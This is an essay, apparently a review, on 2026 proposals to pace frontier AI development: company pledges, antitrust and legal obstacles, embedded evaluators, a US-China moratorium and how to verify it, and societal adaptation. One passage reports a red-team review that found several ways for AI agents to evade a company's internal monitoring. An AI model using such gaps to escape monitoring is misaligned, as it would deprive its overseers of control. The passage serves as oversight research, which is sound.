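Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement in June 2026, and Amodei later cited it when he wrote that the process was starting at Anthropic and across the industry. Also in June, OpenAI and Anthropic published outlines for a federal law. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI had given far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger or set thresholds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators.

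*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet and proposed no date or threshold for a slowdown. The reason they gave was that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

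Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies had to coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to do this before the government got involved.

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

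Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also supported consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law before starting.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

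In November Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. According to Dearnaley, the company has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

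Amodei's November essay also proposed a law letting the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Are the measures too small, or self-serving?

In September, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he should stop the car. After reading the November essay, he raised Amodei's target speed to 85. He especially objects that Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless competitors do. Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

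The forecasts support his view of the size of the measures, since they put the effect of the training delay at only a few days. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives Anthropic practice with a method he would like used for longer periods.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A different reader replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. Evaluators inside the company could find out whether the delay was real by checking how the company used its chips before and during it.

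*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wanted the government to require tests it already ran. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful company leads others to adopt good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

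Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals develop more capable models faster and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to let someone else set the thresholds and choose the inspectors. It does not show that the measures are bad, because a rule can help Anthropic and still reduce the risk.

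### Agreements between rivals

Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking US antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

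On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The subscribers allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order against it. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

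Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask permission before they discuss safety.

An exemption looks unlikely for now. Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

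Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition. Many would welcome guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would reassure the companies, but customers could still sue them.

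One expert doubted that a court could weigh safety against harm to competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that a society of professional engineers lost. The society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

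These antitrust difficulties mostly concern voluntary agreements. If a government orders each company to slow down, the companies don't need to agree with one another. The plaintiffs stress that no agency had required the companies to act. The power to give such an order therefore matters more for a national pause than an antitrust waiver does.

### Can the US government order a pause under existing law?

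The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. It acknowledges that some of its proposals, such as an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal disputes that existing US law would support a pause. No federal statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, so the government would have to interpret an older one broadly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. The reader expects the courts to be just as sceptical if a president used it to slow down a technology. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase production for national defence, so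 using it to restrict data centres would also be new.

Even with a suitable statute in place, an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to publish a draft rule, answer comments and issue the final version, and a judge can then suspend it. If Congress has to pass the statute first, the whole process would probably take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for when coding will be fully automated range from 2027 to 2030, so the rule could easily come too late.

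That estimate may be too pessimistic. The reader's own example of a fast law, the Dodd-Frank Act, took about 15 months after the financial crisis. Adding 24 months for a rule gives a little over three years, though setting up an agency and defending the rule in court could add more. Congress can also put a requirement directly into a statute. Another reader points out that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

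The government's treatment of Fable 5 in June showed that officials can act within hours on doubtful legal authority if the company obeys. But they relied on export controls, which concern foreign access and would not obviously cover a training run inside an American company. State laws are no substitute. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but submitting them does not stop a developer from training a model.

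A president could perhaps order a short halt and hope that companies comply before a court rules on it. A pause long enough to be useful needs a firmer legal basis, which is a good reason to draft the law before an emergency.

### Inspectors inside the companies

A national pause also needs people who can check that companies obey it. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic offers them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They can examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

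METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) shows what such access can reveal. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI (2026) reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

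The review is good evidence that inspectors can find serious gaps and that a company may fix them. But the public learned about the gaps three months later, and a three-week test cannot show whether a company keeps to a limit all year. To enforce a cap on research computing power, inspectors would need continuous access to the records of every job.

Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators voluntarily, so they can also send them away. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work effectively because the law requires banks to let them in. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and a poorly paid evaluator with the same skills would probably apply for one. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He cites a critic who considers METR too small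 and too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill to be a real check.

Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by requiring every frontier company to give evaluators access. It would also have to specify who pays the evaluators and whether they may later work for the companies they inspected. The AI Futures Project suggests vetting inspectors and negotiating their access in advance so they can start quickly. It adds that AI models could do some of the checking without leaking trade secrets to a competitor, because the inspectors can erase a model's memory afterwards.

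### Would a US pause slow China too?

The main objection to a national pause is that China would take the lead. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. The company thinks the United States is already in a strong position and should mainly avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

The AI Futures Project replies that China depends heavily on American progress. Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered, so a US pause would leave them with less to copy. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that Chinese developers would progress at one third to two thirds of their current speed.

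The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying. Chinese companies could also keep distilling the American models already on sale. The slowdown might therefore come mostly after they had caught up with those models, too late to protect the American lead. Restricting access to the best existing models during the pause would make this less likely.

Racing may not keep the United States ahead if other countries can steal its models. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot yet protect their model weights from foreign governments, so China might get a dangerous model soon after an American company built it. A pause could increase the American lead in the most important models if companies used it to improve their security, but without those improvements it would only give thieves more time.

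The United States could also resume development if China came close to overtaking it. It would need to know how advanced China's unreleased models were, and be able to restart quickly, to do this safely. Tighter controls on chip exports would give it more room for error. Amodei supports such controls and, according to Mowshowitz, argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

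The United States could therefore probably pause for a few months without losing its lead over China, and perhaps for up to a year if companies improved their security and restricted access to their best models. After that, it would have to resume development or persuade China to slow down too.

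## An international moratorium and how to verify it

If the United States and China stopped frontier development together, neither would have to fear that the other was pulling ahead, but each would need proof that the other had stopped. An agreement therefore has to define the banned activity precisely enough for inspectors to recognise a breach, set a threshold below which people can work freely, and name the countries it binds. It also has to specify who may inspect what, how the parties punish a breach, which uses are exempt and how the ban ends.

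Two proposals cover nearly all of this subject. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI for a halt that could last decades. It estimates that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. It therefore calls for every country to take part. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, starts with a much shorter halt and continues with slower development under joint supervision. It would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

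### The two plans clause by clause

| Clause | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Banned activity | Large training runs, and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier | At first all new training runs, later any above a shared ceiling |
| Threshold | 10^24 operations; runs above 10^22 need approval | A level of capability that both countries raise together |
| Parties | The US and China lead, and all other countries may join | The US and China, with others joining later as observers |
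| Inspection | Continuous, at every site with more than 16 H100s | Each side audits the other's licensed data centres |
| Penalties | Sanctions and loss of chips, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Destruction of new data centres if the deal collapses |
| Exemptions | Existing models, small runs, and narrow uses such as medicine | Business use of AI; customers' activity stays private |
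| Lifting | After years of proven success in alignment, expert consensus and controls on misuse | In steps, with superintelligence only once alignment is solved |

The MIRI limit is low. Developers trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. For a run between the two thresholds, a developer would show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose cautious figures because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

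Their draft also bans research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Work on a single application, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls "total research transparency". Companies would publish their model designs and training methods so that everyone could spot dangerous ones, but keep the weights secret because a hidden project could use them.

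Plan A is vague about what happens after someone spots a danger. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the response as "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The MIRI draft has a faster procedure. The head of its technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

The plans differ most over how long an agreement can last. The AI Futures Project expects that even a well-run full pause could collapse into another race within about a decade. It would rather use the time to build AI at the level of top human experts, keep it in secure data centres and have it work on alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems may be unable to solve alignment, or may not honestly try. The MIRI draft therefore better suits someone who is more confident that a treaty would hold than that such systems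 could be contained.

Plan A also needs a way to take capabilities back if the deal fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its chips rather than let the rival capture them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious worry, verification works and both sides can rely on the chips being destroyed. If the chips survived, the race would resume with far more computing power than before.

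### Counting and locating the chips

Both plans start with chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. Inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Governments would require owners to register them. They would then compare the register with sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to do this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

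Satellite imagery can help verify a moratorium at large sites. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, although in China a building often covers the substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what their owners had announced. It found enough discrepancies to conclude that nobody should rely on company statements and permits alone.

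Inspectors at declared sites could borrow methods from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to confirm that nuclear material stays where it should. Seals and cameras would work equally well on a switched-off rack of chips. They are much less useful once the chips are running, because training a model and serving customers look the same on camera.

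Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal breaches that cameras miss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect both to be critical to any agreement in the near future, since neither needs new technology. The MIRI draft would cancel non-disclosure agreements that stop people from reporting a breach, and offer asylum to informants and their families.

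If this evidence points to a hidden site, a country can request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search vehicles leaving the site. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote against it. The MIRI draft instead requires every council member to agree to the inspection. The first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

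### Could a hidden site escape detection?

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table scales up their figures, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The last column gives their rough judgment of how hard each site would be to find.

| H100s | Cost | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Detection |
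|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 0.14 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips to train a model with 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. Sales records would show a large number of chips that never reached a declared site. The hidden site would use as much electricity as about 12,000 American homes, so it would need a substation and cooling equipment that satellites might detect, and its staff might also reveal the project.

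Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any one year the records have a 40% chance of exposing the site, satellites 40% and informants 30%, and that the three methods work independently. The chance that all three miss it for a year is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25%, so inspectors have a 75% chance of finding it. But the training run takes only four months, which reduces the chance to 37%. If the government needs a year to build the site first, inspectors have 16 months and the chance rises to 84%. They should therefore put most of their effort into finding sites under construction.

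A site with 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building and exceed the limit in 12 days. The resulting model would be weaker than many models that anyone can already download. The site becomes dangerous if it can link up with other sites or if its owners find much better algorithms.

A small share of missed chips can also be falsely reassuring. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents (another invented figure), 1.5% of them would be 300,000. At a single site, those chips could complete the 10^26 run in four days, but a site that size would be hard to hide. Spread over hundreds of buildings, they would be harder to find but would work much more slowly. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That estimate is less certain than the chip count because it depends on how quickly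 the covert project's algorithms improve, and under Plan A the project could copy published algorithms.

### Telling training from serving customers

After locating the chips, inspectors have to check whether they are being used to train a model. In training, racks of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. When a model answers a customer, the rack sends out little more than text. Inspectors can therefore slow training far more than customer use by removing the fast connections between racks and capping the speed of the rest. For a model with a trillion weights, a full update is about a terabyte. At ten megabytes a second, sending it would take about 28 hours, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second.

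Engineers can partly get around this by compressing the updates and sending them less often. Sending an update compressed a hundredfold takes 17 minutes. Inspectors could respond by regularly wiping each rack's memory, so that a half-trained model could not build up there. In an early test, though, the engineering firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and prove that it had done so.

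Inspectors can also record what goes in and out of a data centre and rerun some of the jobs. If the declared program does not produce the same output, the operator has lied about the job. Checking one job in 1,000 at random would give inspectors a 99.3% chance of catching an operator who misreported 5,000 jobs. However, the machine doing the checking might leak a company's methods or its customers' data.

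| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Registers, sales records, satellites, interviews and whistleblowers | Available now |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals at declared sites | Available now |
| Slower connections between racks | Possible now, but nobody knows how well it would hold up against new training methods |
| Re-running jobs and other monitoring inside data centres | One to two years, on Plan A's estimate |
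| Secure chips that inspectors can check remotely | Two to five years to develop, then at least one or two more to refit existing chips |
| Monitoring everything that existing models do | No good estimate |

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the first equipment for Plan A would cost a few billion dollars, and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. This is cheap compared with the data centres themselves. Until the equipment is ready, the MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

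The last row of the table is the most worrying. A ban on training does not stop existing models from doing AI research, and a model designing a better algorithm looks much like a model helping a customer. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter. If Amodei is right that AI's work on its successors now drives progress, inspectors would also need to know what existing models are working on. Scher and Thiergart think this would take substantial access to data centres and possibly new or modified chips. The MIRI draft would be considerably harder to verify today than when it was written.

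Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* also disputes Plan A's claim that the two countries would not have to trust each other, because they would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Friedman adds that even perfect monitoring cannot give a country a reason to stay in the agreement once it thinks it could win by leaving. Friedman is right about this, although good monitoring would give the other side some warning.

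### When algorithms need less and less compute

Like a cap on training runs, a limit on unregistered chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

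Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. A treaty that limits only chips might therefore fail with little warning, which is why MIRI would also ban research.

Verifying that ban requires monitoring people, so the draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical. But millions of people have at least basic AI skills, and a small group with a new idea might not need many chips. AI models that can do research make the number of people an even poorer guide to how much research a group can do.

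Plan A avoids most of this by letting the research continue in public. But public research reduces the computing power that everyone needs for dangerous training, including anyone cheating on the agreement. Plan A accepts that such an agreement will work only for a limited time, and aims to finish the alignment work before a few hidden computers are enough for such training.

### Who controls the enforcers?

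The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a great deal of power. Together they could amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb a data centre in a country that had never joined, if milder measures had failed. The draft forbids using this as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and the council would review each attack afterwards. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any punishment for its own attack.

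Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds superintelligence without a treaty and manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people would decide how to use it. This may justify having an enforcer, but not giving the enforcer a veto over its own case. Countries could keep the rest of the draft and let a majority of a larger council approve inspections and judge attacks.

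Critics of Plan A have complained of a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this description of rules about chip location. The rules would affect few private people, since hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Researchers have more to fear from the MIRI draft, because it provides for monitoring individuals and punishing them for work that is legal today.

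A long halt would also deprive the world of the benefits of better models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but limit it by allowing today's models to keep running. Their technical body could also permit larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. Plan A would give up much less, because its expert-level systems could work on curing diseases during the 2030s. But this depends on people being able to safely contain millions of such systems, which nobody has yet tried to do.

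### Where governments and the public stand

Public support for a ban has grown since the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause in 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed the institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 a coalition went further and asked for a halt to frontier AI in general, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories include groups with no particular background in AI safety, such as a Nigerian press freedom organisation (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

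Governments have moved more slowly. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the UN called for "urgent action" on AI (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). Later that month, several world leaders spoke at the UN in favour of restraining the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions.

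On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could include a moratorium, but he did not make one a condition.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, makes more specific promises but has fewer supporters. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed, and a moratorium cannot work without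 them.

China's position is harder to predict than its absence from Paris suggests. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, mainly as a way to share the technology. The AI Futures Project thinks China could accept a joint limit because it is behind and would benefit from an agreement that kept the two countries level. By the same reasoning, the United States has less to gain, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation at home. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they suggested building confidence first through smaller steps, such as sharing information.

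Some of the preparation does not need a treaty. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, set up hardware test sites and offer prizes for better methods. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing power abroad. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that such work would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. They are less hopeful about detailed limits on AI in weapons, because inspectors would have to examine mobile devices that armies want to keep secret. An agreement about large data centres is therefore a more realistic start.

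## Preparing society step by step

Even a strict moratorium would leave today's models in use, so society would still have to reduce the harm they can do. People adapt to some technologies without much planning, but slowly. Road deaths rose with the number of cars until about 1970, then fell although the number of cars kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to changes such as seat belts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. Cars had been killing people for more than half a century before deaths began to fall. Dangerous AI capabilities can spread within months, so society has to adapt to them deliberately.

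### The three-step cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. Society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures how well it works. The measurements are used in the next assessment.

To assess the risk from a hypothetical model that finds flaws in the software controlling water pumps, analysts would trace how it could lead to harm: who would attack, which utilities use the software, and what would happen to the people those utilities supply. Evidence can come from a developer's reports on large training runs before the model exists, from safety tests before its release, and from usage statistics or reports of attacks afterwards. Early evidence is less certain but leaves more time to prepare. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws were widespread.

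To choose a response, researchers look for ways to block the path to harm, then compare what each would cost, how much harm it would prevent and how much it would interfere with legitimate uses. Sometimes they have to invent the defence first, as engineers did with the airbag. A trial at a few utilities can show whether a measure works before a government pays for it everywhere.

Carrying out the response can take much longer. Societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the people who need to act may not know about the risk or the remedy, their organisations may lack money and skills, and countries may fail to coordinate. Once the utilities have installed a defence, somebody has to check whether it works, then expand, change or drop it.

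The table sorts the main recommendations of Bernardi and colleagues by step, and adds the operators who have to install the defences.

| Step | Governments | AI developers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Fund risk measurement, set up incident reporting, protect whistleblowers | Test models before release, report plans and risks | Academics improve the tests, auditors check the results |
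| Choose a response | Fund research, decide which harmful uses to punish | Give defenders access to suitable models | Researchers compare costs and run trials |
| Carry it out and measure | Pay for defences, coordinate with other countries | Release models in stages to give others time | Operators install defences, teachers and journalists inform the public |

The cycle has to start again whenever the capability reaches new users. While only vetted partners have the model, the utilities can use its findings to repair their software. After a public release, they also have to watch for attackers who get round the model's filters. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the utilities have to assume that any attacker has the capability. By then a newer model may be finding flaws that the old one missed.

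### Working back from a deadline

The deadline for a defence is the date on which attackers can easily get the capability, for example from an open-weight model. The latest safe date to begin is then:

start = date of wide availability − (time to detect the threat + time to fund the defence + time to install it)

Nobody knows the date of wide availability exactly, so a planner also has to decide how early to aim. Let *L* be the cost of each month the defence is late, and *E* the cost of each month it is ready before anyone needs it. The expected cost is lowest if the planner aims for the date by which the chance that the capability has already spread is:

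E / (E + L)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the planner should aim to be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the capability has already spread. Suppose a frontier model first shows the capability on 1 January 2028, and the planner thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have spread by 1 May and a 50% chance that it will have spread by 1 July. The planner should then aim for 1 May. Suppose also that detecting the threat takes one month, funding takes three and installation takes seven.

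| Stage | Latest start for the July date | Latest start for the May date |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm the threat | 1 August 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Fund the defence | 1 September 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Install it | 1 December 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

Either way, work has to begin months before the dangerous model exists, based on a forecast. If the government has already set the money aside, the May plan can start three months later, but still four months before the model appears. Operators can also protect the most exposed systems first, so that finishing late does less damage.

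*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that open-weight models lag comparable closed ones by four to seven months. It warns against treating this lag as the time defenders have, because a capable attacker may find a substitute sooner by another route, and a fix protects nobody until people have installed it. It recommends listing the groups affected, the substitutes open to each, and what protection can be ready by when.

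A case from 2026 shows how easily funding for defenders can arrive late. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that he expected an open-weight model with strong cyber capabilities at the end of that month. He urged organisations to start with their most important systems instead of waiting for a company-wide rollout. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders with few resources. On Brockman's timetable, the subsidy would come after the model. If installation took seven months, as in the example above, defenders would have had to start in January to finish before the model's release.

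### Measuring readiness

A government also needs to know how well prepared it already is. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) adapt methods that disaster planners use to judge whether a community could withstand a shock. They divide what they want to measure into three categories, then look for available data to use as a proxy for each.

| Category | Indicators for cyberattacks | Indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
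|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of attacks | Population health and density, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity: ability to respond during and just after a shock | Incident response, supply of security staff, how widely people install repairs | Emergency plans, specialists, medical stockpiles |
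| Adaptive capacity: policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

Some of the stand-ins are crude. For example, the number of people in a country who use the code-sharing website GitHub could represent its supply of security professionals. Gandhi and colleagues considered a more exact definition of vulnerability, the harm if society did nothing, but decided it would be too hard to measure. They call their choice of indicators illustrative and want later work to justify it.

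A test of the framework on Australia found gaps in medical stockpiles, the screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity. The test didn't give the country an overall score. Without a defined ideal or results for other countries, it could not show whether Australia was prepared enough. Many of its sources were international rankings, and a country can rank highly even when every country is badly prepared.

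The framework also describes a country at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the country is improving fast enough to meet a deadline. To judge that, a planner would need measures of speed, such as how many weeks utilities take to install a repair. The framework also doesn't cover loss of control over AI, because researchers have not yet worked out what would make a society able to deal with it.

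Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to set stronger safeguards for poorly prepared countries. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise ties how much risk a society can absorb to its resilience, so the same model may be acceptable in one place and too dangerous in another. This country-by-country approach is hard to apply to published weights, which reach the least prepared country as easily as the best prepared one.

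Even a good score would provide little evidence about which defences work. In the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues find that resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and most measures have little evidence supporting them in an AI setting. A defence can also fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work.

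### Who pays and who acts

Organisations tend to spend too little on defences because other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a defence costs a water utility 100, saves it 60 in expected losses and saves its neighbours 90. The defence is worth installing overall, but the utility would lose 40. A subsidy of slightly more than 40 would change its decision. A law making the utility liable for its neighbours' losses could have the same effect, although a bankrupt utility cannot pay for the damage.

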